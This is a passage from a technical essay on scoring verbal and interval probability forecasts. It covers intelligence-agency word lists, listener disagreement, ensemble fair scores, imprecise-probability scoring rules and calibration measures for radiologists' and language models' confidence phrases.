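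How much accuracy this loses depends on whether forecasters can make such fine distinctions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Participants gave numerical probabilities. The researchers rounded each one to the midpoint of its range on the American list and calculated how much the Brier loss rose. They also tried seven equal ranges, three equal ranges (for low, moderate and high confidence) and two (for phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is probably true).

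The table shows the average percentage increase in Brier loss. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of participants each year.

| Forecasters | American list | Seven equal ranges | Three equal ranges | Two equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 31.4 |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Trained groups | 0.8 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 48.6 |
| Superforecasters | 6.1 | 40.4 | 236.1 | 562.0 |

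Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts to the American list consistently made them less accurate, but for most people the loss was tiny. Rounding raised their average Brier loss of 0.153 by 0.7%, or about 0.001. When an analyst believes 40% and says "unlikely", and the listener hears 19%, the increase is about forty times as large. The case against lists is stronger for the best forecasters, although the percentages exaggerate it somewhat, because half of the superforecasters' question scores were 0.032 or lower and a small absolute change is a large percentage of such a low score.

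Equal ranges would make midpoint scoring reward honest forecasts without any correction, but they can also reduce accuracy. In the results, rounding superforecasters' forecasts to seven equal ranges lost more than six times as much accuracy as rounding them to the ranges in the American list. Good forecasters often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the American ranges are narrow. If someone correctly says 100%, rounding to the midpoint of the top American range adds 0.0006 to their loss, while rounding to the midpoint of the top seventh of the scale adds 0.005.

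Mitchell and Ferro instead favor equal ranges, which they show bring a rule closely related to the corrected one as near as possible to the ordinary Brier score. But their criterion apparently gives every probability the same weight, and 19% of the tournament forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. With forecasts like these, an agency would do better to keep narrow ranges at the ends and use the corrected rule.

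Rounding can help an overconfident forecaster. When Friedman and colleagues analyzed the most extreme forecasts separately, they found that rounding them to seven equal ranges slightly improved the median score across all participants, by 7.5% under the log score. But rounding hurt superforecasters' scores most on these same kinds of forecasts.

The researchers also estimated how many equal ranges each person needed for rounding to cause no detectable loss. The average superforecaster needed about 11, more than the seven on any of the American lists. People with one hour of training in probability needed more ranges than those without it, but education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. An agency that trains its analysts may therefore find that they need more ranges than its word list provides.

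The participants didn't choose words, so the experiment measures only the information lost to rounding, not any mistakes analysts make in choosing words or any gaming of the boundaries between terms. The participants were also volunteers. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not apply to forecasts about the distant future.

### When the speaker or the scorer leaves the list

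Mitchell and Ferro's result assumes that the forecaster has an exact probability in mind and knows both the list and the scoring rule. An analyst who can only say that the probability is "somewhere between 40 and 50%" could honestly use either of two terms on the American list, and the result does not determine which one to use.

The forecaster must also use a term from the list. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but their written advice to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favorable. Today's list would call a 30% chance "unlikely", but it has no range for "a fair chance", so a scorer couldn't use it to score the advice as written.

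Publishing a list doesn't ensure that analysts use it. The American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, published in 2017, included a chart of fourteen probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them, as Friedman and colleagues note. The agencies stated their confidence instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Some practitioners would also prefer different terms. One, writing in The Cipher Brief, proposes a scale on which "possible" means 30–50%, which the official list splits between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance".

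The scorer has to follow the list as well. If the scorer takes "unlikely" to mean about 20%, as an ordinary listener might, the analyst who believes the chance is 43% again does better by saying "roughly even chance".

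## What does a forecaster have reason to say when listeners' readings vary?

Most people who hear a forecast in words have never seen an official list, and they interpret the words differently. Suppose a scorer accounts for this by asking each listener what number the word conveyed, computing a Brier loss for each reading, and giving the forecaster the average loss.

Let p be the forecaster's belief, and let the chosen word have mean reading m and spread s. A listener whose reading is r brings an expected loss of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any number. To average this over listeners, write r − p as (r − m) + (m − p) and square it:

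(r − m)² + 2(r − m)(m − p) + (m − p)²

The first piece averages s², because that is what a squared standard deviation is. The middle piece averages zero, because readings above the mean balance readings below it. The expected loss is therefore

(m − p)² + s² + p(1 − p).

As before, the forecaster can't change the last term. The other two make up the avoidable loss. One is the squared distance between the forecaster's belief and the mean reading. The other grows as listeners disagree more, even if their readings are right on average.

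Suppose the forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and can say only "likely" or "better than even". Half of the listeners read "likely" as 55% and half as 85%, so m = 0.70 and s = 0.15. Half read "better than even" as 55% and half as 65%, so m = 0.60 and s = 0.05.

| Word | Distance, (m − p)² | Spread, s² | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Better than even | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

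On average, listeners take "likely" to mean exactly the probability the forecaster believes, yet it scores worse than "better than even", which understates that belief by ten points on average. Every listener who hears "likely" is 15 points off, whereas half of those who hear "better than even" are 15 points off and half are 5 points off.

The derivation assumes that, once the forecaster has chosen a word, listeners' readings of it are unrelated to whether the event happens. This assumption fails if listeners have their own knowledge about the event. A farmer who has looked at the sky may read "likely" as a higher number on days that do turn wet. The expected loss then falls by twice the covariance between reading and outcome. In the example, a correlation of only about 0.16 would cancel the whole spread term for "likely". Some of the variation that looks like confusion about a word may therefore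 reflect useful information about the event.

### Where the best word changes

To find the belief at which the forecaster should switch from one word to the other, set the two avoidable losses equal. Let "better than even" have mean m₁ and spread s₁, and let "likely" have m₂ and s₂:

(m₁ − p)² + s₁² = (m₂ − p)² + s₂²

The p² terms cancel, which leaves a linear equation with the solution

p = (m₁ + m₂)/2 + (s₂² − s₁²) / (2(m₂ − m₁)).

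The first part is the point halfway between the two mean readings. The second part moves the boundary toward the vaguer word, so that word covers fewer beliefs. In the example, the halfway point is 0.65 and the shift is 0.02/0.2 = 0.10, so the forecaster should say "likely" only for beliefs above 0.75. Listeners read "likely" as 0.70 on average, so this forecaster never uses the word for a belief of 0.70.

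This happens whenever the squared spreads of two words differ by more than the squared distance between their means. Words with similar means are therefore the most susceptible, because even a small difference in spread can outweigh the difference in means.

This matters less for these two words than the example suggests. With the means and spreads from Kucharski's quiz, the switching point is 67.4%, only two points above the halfway point of 65.4%.

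The analysis so far assumes that listeners' readings stay fixed. But listeners who notice that a forecaster says "likely" only above 75% may start to read the word differently, and the boundary will then move again.

### Scoring the average reading

A scorer who doesn't want to penalize the forecaster for disagreement among listeners can average their readings and compute one loss from the mean. The expected loss is then (m − p)² + p(1 − p), where m is the mean reading and p is the forecaster's belief, so the forecaster does best with the word whose mean reading is nearest p. In the example, the boundary returns to 65% and a forecaster who believes 70% says "likely".

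The two procedures differ by exactly s², whatever the outcome. Suppose one listener reads "likely" as 55% and another as 85%. If it rains, their losses are 0.2025 and 0.0225, which average 0.1125. The loss for their average reading, 70%, is 0.09, which is 0.0225 lower. *Probability Contracts* (2026) applies the two-number case of this identity to language models that give different probabilities for the same event through different interfaces. Replacing two probabilities with their mean lowers the average expected Brier loss by a quarter of their squared difference.

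But the scorer needs a good estimate of the mean reading. If the scorer averages the readings of n randomly chosen listeners, the spread term shrinks only to s²/n. With nine listeners, the switching point in the example is about 66%.

The next table applies both procedures to the nine phrases whose readings appeared earlier. The ranges are calculated from the means and spreads in Thimons's table, assuming a forecaster who may use only these nine phrases and knows how listeners read them. They are not observations of real forecasters.

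| Phrase | Mean reading (%) | Best for these beliefs if the scorer averages the losses (%) | Best for these beliefs if the scorer uses the mean reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 3.9 | 0–14.5 | 0–11.5 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 14.5–32.7 | 11.5–29.5 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | none | 29.5–45.0 |
| About even | 50.0 | 32.7–56.1 | 45.0–53.5 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | none | 53.5–57.6 |
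| Better than even | 58.1 | 56.1–67.4 | 57.6–65.4 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 67.4–79.5 | 65.4–79.0 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 79.5–84.8 | 79.0–89.7 |
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 84.8–100 | 89.7–100 |

The largest effect is in the middle of the scale, where the vaguest phrases are. An analyst who believes 40% does best with "might happen" if the scorer uses the mean reading. If the scorer averages the losses, the avoidable loss is 0.031 for "might happen" but only 0.011 for "about even", so the analyst should say "about even", even though almost everyone will read it as ten points higher than the analyst's belief. Averaging the losses also rules out "realistic possibility". Its mean is almost the same as that of "better than even", but its spread is much wider, so it is the worse choice for every possible belief. With all nineteen of the quiz's phrases available, nine would never be the best choice.

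"Highly likely" follows the same pattern as the invented example. Its mean reading is 85.3%, but a forecaster who believes 85.3% does slightly better with "almost certain", which overstates the belief but has half the spread. This result is fragile because squaring gives a lot of weight to the few misread answers that Thimons left in. If one respondent in 200 misread "highly likely" as "highly unlikely" and typed 5%, those answers would account for about a quarter of the phrase's squared spread, and removing them would reverse the result. A scorer who averages the losses has to decide whether such errors should count against forecasters.

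### Two readers instead of a survey

The spread term can also be removed without knowing the mean reading. Take two listeners at random, let their readings be M₁ and M₂ and the outcome X, and score the forecaster by

(M₁ − X)(M₂ − X).

If the two readings are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which for a given outcome X is (m − X)². Its expected value is (m − p)² + p(1 − p), the same as if the scorer knew the mean reading m exactly.

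Suppose one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and the other takes it to mean 85%. The loss is 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.0675 if it rains and 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.4675 if it stays dry. Each loss is 0.045 lower than the average of the two readers' Brier losses, because multiplying the readers' errors together instead of squaring each one subtracts half of the squared disagreement. The subtraction is zero when the two readers agree, and it averages s² over many pairs.

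Meteorologists met the same problem with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts made by running a model several times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run either produces rain or doesn't, and a common scoring method treats the share of wet runs as a probability. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, shows that this method rewards models whose runs vary too little. If the true chance of rain is 25% and there are two runs, a model gets the best expected score by never producing rain. With eight runs, it does best by producing rain 21% of the time. For two runs, the adjusted Brier score that Ferro recommends reduces to the product above. Waghmare and Ziegel give a general formula for samples of any size, and with squared differences it amounts to averaging the product over every pair of readers.

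One reader is not enough to remove this bias. Ferro proves that with a single run, the only scores free of it are useless ones that any reasonable forecast would optimize. A similar argument applies to words. A score based on one reading can ignore spread only if it is linear in that reading, since any curve would make scattered readings score differently from identical ones with the same mean. But a linear score has the same defect as absolute error, because the forecaster would do best with whichever word has the most extreme mean reading.

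The two readers must also be independent. If their readings have correlation c, the expected loss still contains c × s². Asking the same person twice may remove hardly anything, and asking two colleagues who learned the same house style is not much better. With a correlation of 0.5 for both words in the invented example, the switching point is 70% instead of 65%. Ferro gives a further correction for ensembles with a known, constant correlation, but shows that it fails if the scorer estimates the correlation from the ensemble being evaluated. For some other kinds of dependence, no useful correction exists. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) similarly notes that training a weather model on a corrected score no longer optimizes for the proper score if the ensemble members are not independent.

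A smaller drawback is that the loss is zero whenever either reader is exactly right. If one reader takes a phrase to mean 0%, the other takes it to mean 90%, and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster gets a perfect score. The average over many forecasts is still correct, but a single score is a poor guide to how well the forecaster did.

### Listeners who hear certainty

The log score penalizes disagreement much more heavily near the ends of the scale. Suppose a forecaster believes 95% and says "almost certain", and 2% of listeners take this to mean 100%. If the event doesn't happen, each of those listeners gets a score of minus infinity, and so does the average over all listeners, however the other 98% read the phrase. Since the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of this, the expected score is also minus infinity. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes the same problem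 for automatic classifiers, where a single zero probability for the true class makes the log loss of a whole dataset infinite. Under the Brier score, each listener who hears 100% adds just 0.0025 to the avoidable loss.

Under the log score, a forecaster who isn't certain should therefore avoid any word that even one listener might take to mean certainty. Few people in the quiz read "almost certain" that way, but one such listener among thousands is enough reason to avoid it.

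Scorers can cap readings, for example by treating 100% as 99%, but the size of the penalty then depends on the cap. If a forecaster believes 95%, a listener whose reading is capped at 99% adds 0.04 more to the expected penalty than one who reads the word as 95%. With a cap of 99.9%, the difference is 0.15. Averaging the readings before taking the logarithm is safer. If 2% of listeners hear 100% and the others hear 95%, the mean reading is 95.1% and the score is finite.

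Even when no listener reads the words as certainty, the Brier and log scores penalize disagreement differently. For a belief of 70%, readings split evenly between 55% and 85% add 0.0225 to the expected Brier loss. For a belief of 95%, readings split evenly between 92% and 98% add 0.0009, which is 25 times less. The same disagreements add 0.060 and 0.012 to the expected log loss, so the second is only five times less.

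The two-reader trick doesn't work for the log score. Multiplying readings together can produce squares, cubes and other powers of the mean reading, but no fixed number of readers gives its exact logarithm.

### Is the charge for spread a fault?

Whether a scorer should penalize disagreement among listeners about what a forecast means depends on how the forecast is used. If each listener acts separately on their own reading, the penalty corresponds to a real loss.

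Suppose each of many farmers can protect a crop from rain by spending a fraction c of its value, and rain destroys any unprotected crop. A farmer should pay if the probability of rain is above c. Suppose also that the forecaster says "likely" to mean 70%, and that 70% is right. A farmer with c = 0.60 who reads "likely" as 55% will not pay, and loses 0.70 of the crop's value on average instead of 0.60. A farmer with c = 0.80 who reads it as 85% will pay 0.80 to avoid an average loss of 0.70. Each farmer's reading of the word adds 0.10 to the average loss.

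If farmers' costs are evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and unrelated to their readings, the average waste for a reading r is half of (r − p)². The avoidable Brier loss is therefore twice the average waste. In the invented example, "likely" wastes 1.1% of the value of the crops and "better than even" wastes 0.6%, so the farmers are better off hearing "better than even", although their readings of it are wrong on average.

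This is a special case of a theorem that Mark Schervish proved in 1989. As *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains, every sufficiently regular proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted total of the losses from simple decisions like the farmers', with one decision for each cost. The Brier score weights every cost equally. The log score gives more weight to costs near 0 and 1, which is why readings near certainty affect it so much. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) makes the same connection and suggests that the log score's weighting may suit decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

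This comparison assumes equal weight on every cost, but people in a real audience often face similar costs. If every farmer can protect the crop for half its value, everyone who hears "likely" pays, whether they read it as 55% or 85%, and the disagreement does no harm. If protection costs 68% of the crop's value, "likely" is the better word, because half of the farmers who hear it correctly pay, while none who hear "better than even" do. "Better than even" wins overall only because it stops farmers with costs between 70% and 85% from paying too much.

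*Probability Contracts* found such exceptions in practice. Its decision-maker could answer yes, answer no or defer for a fixed penalty. Using the mean of a model's two probabilities usually led to better decisions than picking one at random, but it led to worse decisions in 3 of 20 combinations of model and penalty, even though the mean always has the better expected Brier score.

The charge for varied readings is hardest to justify when someone wants to know what the forecaster believes. An editor might combine several analysts' judgements by looking up the mean reading of each analyst's word. If the analysts' pay depends on losses averaged over listeners, one who believes 70% writes "better than even" and the editor records 60%. Without the charge, the same analyst writes "likely" and the editor records 70%. The charge also makes it hard to compare forecasters with different audiences.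 Two forecasters with the same beliefs and the same words will get different scores if one has readers who differ more in how they interpret those words.

A committee that pools its members' readings before acting is in much the same position as the editor. The members' errors partly cancel, so the mean reading is what matters, and a word that everyone misreads in the same direction is worse than one whose readings scatter around the right number.

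Specialists in ensemble forecasts disagree along similar lines. Ferro prefers the corrected score for ensembles that users treat as random samples, because it evaluates the distribution that the runs came from. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the forecast-scoring package scoringrules, says in effect that people have to make decisions from the runs they have, not from the unknown distribution behind them. The package therefore leaves the correction off by default.

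Removing the penalty for varied readings also has a drawback, because the forecaster then has no reason to be clear. Under mean-reading scoring, someone who believes 57% does best with "realistic possibility", even though listeners' readings of it vary widely. With the penalty, the forecaster would say "better than even", or simply "57%" if the rules allow numbers. This seems a good reason to keep the penalty for a public warning that thousands of people will act on separately. For reports between colleagues who want to learn each other's beliefs, mean-reading scoring is the better choice.

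### One range of beliefs for each word

Under any of these scores, the forecaster's choice of word reveals at most which range their belief p falls in. Each word has one average loss if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected loss is a straight line in p, just as for the terms on an official list. The forecaster chooses the word whose line is lowest at p. As p rises from 0 to 1, each line can be the lowest over at most one unbroken stretch, so every score on a finite vocabulary divides beliefs into intervals, one for each word the forecaster ever has reason to use.

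This holds for any scoring rule, including the Brier and log scores with or without a penalty for spread. Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied the general problem, in which someone answers a multiple-choice question about an uncertain event and receives a payment that depends on the answer and the outcome. They determined exactly when such payments can make the truthful answer the best one.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) restates and extends their condition in geometric terms. Each answer has a point and a weight, and each belief is assigned to the answer for which the squared distance to the point, minus the weight, is smallest. The resulting regions are called a power diagram. Payments can make truthful answers optimal if and only if the regions of belief form a power diagram. The avoidable loss (m − p)² + s² has this form, with the word's mean reading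 as the point and −s² as the weight. A vaguer word therefore needs a mean reading closer to the forecaster's belief to be the best choice.

For a yes-or-no event, the condition allows any division of beliefs into consecutive intervals. It is stricter for events with three outcomes, such as sun, cloud or rain, where beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line. Some divisions of the triangle into neat polygons are not power diagrams, so no payment can make forecasters follow them. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) describes how to test whether a proposed division is a power diagram.

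The condition also rules out some natural ways of speaking. Suppose a forecaster says "uncertain" when their belief is 25% or 75%, but "about even" when it is 50%. No score can make all three choices strictly best, because if the line for "uncertain" is lowest at both 25% and 75%, it is also lowest everywhere in between.

Within these limits, the scorer can put the boundaries almost anywhere by raising or lowering a word's loss by a fixed amount. A scorer who has measured the spreads can subtract s² from each word's loss, which creates the same incentives as scoring the mean reading. Mitchell and Ferro's corrected rule for official lists similarly subtracts w²/4, but this amount depends on the width of a word's official range rather than on how much listeners disagree.

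Moving a boundary changes which beliefs go with a word, but the forecaster still uses the same word for every belief within a range, just as with an official list. Choosing between words at random wouldn't help, because it lowers the expected score everywhere except at a boundary, where the two words do equally well. Ten words can separate at most ten ranges of belief, so a scorer who wants to know more must offer more words or accept a different kind of report.

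## Can a vague forecast be scored as a range or a distribution instead of one number?

An analyst who can say only that the chance of an attack is "somewhere between 40 and 50%" has no single number to report. The scorer could let the analyst report the range. If the forecast is instead a word that listeners read differently, the scorer could treat the word as a distribution of the probabilities they take it to mean.

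Scoring a freely chosen range is harder than scoring a term from an official word list, because the forecaster chooses both ends of the range and the honest answer depends on two numbers. With a list, the forecaster has one number in mind and picks the term whose range contains it.

### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, start with a natural extension of the Brier score. The forecaster reports a lower probability l and an upper probability u. The loss is (1 − u)² if the event happens and l² if it doesn't, so the rule always uses the end of the range that gives the lower loss. A forecast of "0 to 100%" then always has zero loss, so the rule needs a penalty for width. But adding the width itself to the loss penalizes ranges too heavily. A forecaster whose honest range is 25–75% would lose 0.0625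 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happened, while one who said exactly 50% would lose only 0.25.

No other charge solves the problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous score consisting of a single number can make the true range the strictly best report for every forecaster. ("Continuous" means that a small change in the report changes the score only slightly.)

To see why, we can plot each range as a point whose coordinates are its losses under the two outcomes. If another range does at least as well in both outcomes, a forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest one. If this is ruled out for every pair of ranges, all the points must lie on a falling curve, where a lower loss in one outcome means a higher loss in the other. But a range takes two numbers to describe and a position on the curve takes only one, so a continuous rule must give at least two different ranges the same losses.

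The forecaster also needs a way to compare reports, because one report may have the better expected score at a probability of 40% and another at 50%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, first try requiring the honest report to do at least as well as any other at every probability in the forecaster's range, but they show that only a constant score meets this standard.

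Suppose a forecaster honestly believes "0 to 100%". That range includes both 0% and 100%, so reporting it must score at least as well as any other report, whether or not the event happens. A second forecaster believes exactly 70%. Reporting 70% can't beat "0 to 100%" in either outcome, but because that is the honest report, it must do at least as well on average. The two reports must therefore get the same score in each outcome. The same argument applies to every other belief short of certainty.

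### Two losses for a pessimist

Seidenfeld and colleagues get further by assuming that forecasters are pessimists, who judge each report by its worst expected score over their range of probabilities. To learn the lower end of the range, l, the scorer sets a penalty of (1 − l)² if the event happens and 1 + l² if it doesn't. The extra 1 doesn't depend on the report, but it makes the penalty worse if the event doesn't happen, so a pessimist works with the lowest probability in their range, p. The expected penalty is then 1 − 2pl + l², which is smallest at l = p. Moving the extra 1 to the other outcome reveals the upper end in the same way.

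Each loss works on its own, but adding them together can reward a dishonest report. A forecaster whose honest range is 0–100% would have a total loss of 2 for reporting it, whatever the outcome, compared with 1.5 for saying exactly 50%. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore have the forecaster compare reports on the first loss and use the second only to break ties, which makes the honest range strictly best.

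Keeping reports honest this way has serious drawbacks. An employer can't turn the pair of losses into a bonus, because any fixed weighting of the two produces a single continuous score, which the theorem rules out. In a ranking of forecasters, the second loss would hardly ever matter, since totals on the first would rarely tie exactly. The forecasters must also be pessimists, because an analyst who thinks "40 to 50%, so call it 45%" would report 45% for both ends.

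### Weighing false claims against missed ones

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, keeps a single-number score and gives up strict properness. Konek treats a forecast as a set of bets that the forecaster endorses. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 50–70% would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, would sell that ticket for 70 cents or more, and would do neither at prices in between. A forecaster can err by endorsing a bet that loses or by failing to endorse one that wins. Widening the range reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. Konek's scores add up both kinds, weighted by the money lost or missed.

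Suppose the scorer considers every ticket price from 0 to 100 cents equally and counts money lost twice as heavily as money missed. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

2(1 − u)² + (1 − l)² if it rains, and 2l² + u² if it stays dry.

A forecaster who reports 50–70% loses 0.43 if it rains and 0.99 if it doesn't. Reporting 45–75% reduces those losses to 0.4275 and 0.9675, so the wider range is better whatever the forecaster believes. Even someone who believes exactly 60% does best by reporting a range, of about 43–75%. The width therefore reflects the scorer's weights, not how vague the forecaster's belief is. With equal weights, the loss is the sum of the Brier losses of the two ends, and anyone with an exact belief does best by reporting it as a single number.

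The scorer could stop other reports from beating 50–70% by giving money lost a weight of 1.53 instead of 2, but this would put other ranges at a disadvantage. Konek's general aim has the same limitation, because it also fits the score to one opinion. Konek wants each coherent opinion, meaning one that doesn't endorse bets that are sure to lose, to have a score under which no rival does better in every outcome. Under that same score, every incoherent opinion should have a rival that does better in every outcome. For events with three outcomes, Konek constructs a score that meets the first condition for a given coherent opinion, but whether it meets the second depends on two conjectures. Even if both are true, the scorer must know the opinion in advance to choose the right score.

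Konek accepts that forecasters will sometimes report tactically and argues that this can be useful. A score can push an overly cautious forecaster to say something more informative, and public health officials may want experts to be more cautious than they naturally are. Continuous scores are also necessary for training neural networks with standard tools. These are good reasons to use such a score, but they do not justify treating the reported range as the forecaster's belief.

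Organizations successfully score ranges when the forecast is about a quantity. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths for the US government, penalized each range for its width and added a further penalty if the true figure fell outside it. This method doesn't work for the probability of a yes-or-no event, where the true figure is either 1 or 0. With the penalty set for 80% ranges, anyone who thinks the probability is between 10% and 90% does best by reporting "0 to 100%".

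### Telling the forecaster how the range will be used

Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision, which they resolve by bringing in the person who will act on the forecast. This decision-maker announces how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging the probabilities or by preparing for the worst one, and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds.

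Reporting the honest range now does as well as any other report, but so does reporting any single number that leads to the same decision. If the decision-maker averages the two ends, "50–70%" and "60%" produce the same action and the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that this tie is unavoidable for every decision method that respects unanimity, meaning that the method ranks one action above another whenever that action is better under every probability in the range.

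They break the tie with chance. The decision-maker tells the forecaster which methods are possible and how likely each one is, but draws the method only after receiving the report. For a rain forecast scored with the Brier rule, the decision-maker could draw a weight w evenly between 0 and 1 and use the probability wl + (1 − w)u. Let the forecaster's true range be p to q, and suppose the forecaster judges each draw by the matching mixture of their own beliefs, wp + (1 − w)q. If a = l − p and b = u − q are the errors at the two ends, the avoidable loss averages

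(a² + ab + b²)/3.

This is zero only if both errors are zero, so the honest range is strictly best.

The proof depends on the forecaster adopting whatever mixture the decision-maker draws. A forecaster who thinks "50 to 70%, so call it 60%" and judges every draw by that 60% has an avoidable loss of about 0.003 from reporting the range and none from reporting 60%. The proof also requires a decision in which every change in probability calls for a different action. A farmer who can only protect a crop or not would take the same action for many ranges. Finally, the decision-maker must pay according to a randomly chosen method, even if they would always prefer to prepare for the worst.

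When a forecaster's uncertainty is a distribution instead of a range, no score that depends only on the outcome can give them a reason to reveal the spread. Suppose they think the chance of rain is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Their overall probability of rain is 70%, so every report has the same expected score for them as for someone who is sure the chance is 70%.

### Radiologists' phrases as distributions

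Distributions are more useful for describing how people read a phrase. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of 142 radiologists about the terms in their reports. Their readings of "possibly" varied widely. About 18% took it to mean a probability of 10–25%, 17% a probability of 25–75%, and 5% a probability of 0–5%.

The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the answers for each phrase. Unlike a membership function, this flexible curve is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β. The mean reading is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means readers agree more closely. For "maybe", Wang and colleagues suggest Beta(2,2), which has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

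They then generalized a common measure of calibration. The ordinary calibration error groups forecasts by their stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and how often the events happened, and averages the gaps. In the new version, each phrase counts partly toward every probability, in proportion to the height of its curve there. Let f(s) be the density of readings at s, and let r(s) be how often the events behind those readings happened. The generalized error is

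∫ |r(s) − s| f(s) ds.

Suppose someone describes every event as "maybe" and half of them happen. The mean reading matches the frequency, but the error is 0.1875. Since r(s) is one half everywhere, the formula gives the average distance between a reading and 50%. A phrase that everyone read as 50% would have an error of 0 for the same events.

The measure can also favor understatement. Suppose a forecaster uses two phrases equally often. Listeners' readings s of the first phrase have density 2s and a mean of 67%, and their readings of the second have density 2(1 − s) and a mean of 33%. If the events happen at rates equal to these means, the error is 0.167. If the first phrase's events always happen and the second's never do, the error is 0. For example, 90% of the readings at 90% come from the first phrase, so 90% of the events behind those readings happen. The pooled readings are then calibrated,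 although each phrase greatly understates what the speaker could have said.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The two scans in each pair were taken at most 12 hours apart. They treated the more detailed CT report as the truth, while allowing for its own uncertain phrases. Conditions that radiologists called "possible" were present more often than the phrase suggested, and those they called "likely" were present less often. Radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection.

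The researchers also developed a way to recommend different phrases. They calculated how much replacing one phrase with another would change the calibration error, then used optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities, to decide how many uses of each phrase to change. They also penalized large changes in how often each phrase appears overall. For edema (excess fluid in the lungs), the method recommended "may" in place of "present" and "likely". This improved both the calibration error and the Brier score on reports held back for testing. No radiologists tried the advice in practice, and Wang and colleagues warn against changing every "present" to "maybe", which would make the reports much less informative.

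Another test used language models from 2024 that answered questions and chose one of 12 phrases to express their confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, changing the phrases reduced the ordinary calibration error of three leading models from 0.22–0.28 to 0.04–0.10. Their Brier scores improved from 0.28–0.31 to 0.21. But the models answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so giving every answer a 34% chance of being right would have scored about 0.22. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the models less confident overall, not from separating right answers from wrong ones.

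### Faithfulness Divergence

Disagreement among listeners increases a Brier loss averaged over them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) want disagreement to lower the loss when an answer is wrong. They argue that a false answer should count as a bigger surprise if every reader took it to be nearly certain than if readers disagreed about how confident it sounded.

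Their measure, Faithfulness Divergence (FD), also starts with a Beta distribution of readings. It treats this distribution as a prior belief, updates it once on whether the answer was right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), and multiplies the size of the update by the strength of agreement:

FD = (α + β) × KL(Beta(α + y, β + 1 − y) ‖ Beta(α, β)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A lower FD is better. In a test on four groups of answers, FD was the only one of four measures to rank the groups in the order Yeh and colleagues expected. The test confirms that the formula matches their idea of surprise, but it doesn't show what speakers would do if rewarded for a low FD.

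If readers agree very closely on a mean reading m, FD approaches

(y − m)² / (2m(1 − m)).

The numerator is the Brier loss, but the denominator also depends on the report, so the score is not proper. A forecaster with belief p minimizes the expected ratio by choosing a phrase whose odds m/(1 − m) equal the square root of the honest odds p/(1 − p). A belief of 70% has odds of 2.33, whose square root is 1.53, so the best phrase is one that readers take to mean about 60%.

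As agreement approaches zero, FD also approaches zero, regardless of the mean reading or the outcome, so the most ambiguous phrase available scores best. Even a moderately ambiguous phrase can score better than an honest one, as the table shows for a speaker who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right.

| How readers take the phrase | FD if right | FD if wrong | Expected FD at a 70% belief |
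|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads 70% | 0.214 | 1.167 | 0.500 |
| Everyone reads 60% | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.458 |
| Everyone reads 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Readings spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.386 |

For beliefs from about 18% to 82%, the phrase in the last row has a lower expected FD than any phrase that readers all interpret the same way, even though it gives them no information. An honest phrase whose meaning readers closely agree on has an expected FD of 0.5 at every belief. An expert who is 99% sure and says so can therefore expect the same result as someone who is guessing and says "fifty-fifty".

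Yeh and colleagues present FD as a relative measure for diagnosing individual answers. They say it is not a proper scoring rule or a training objective, and they recommend reading it alongside calibration measures.

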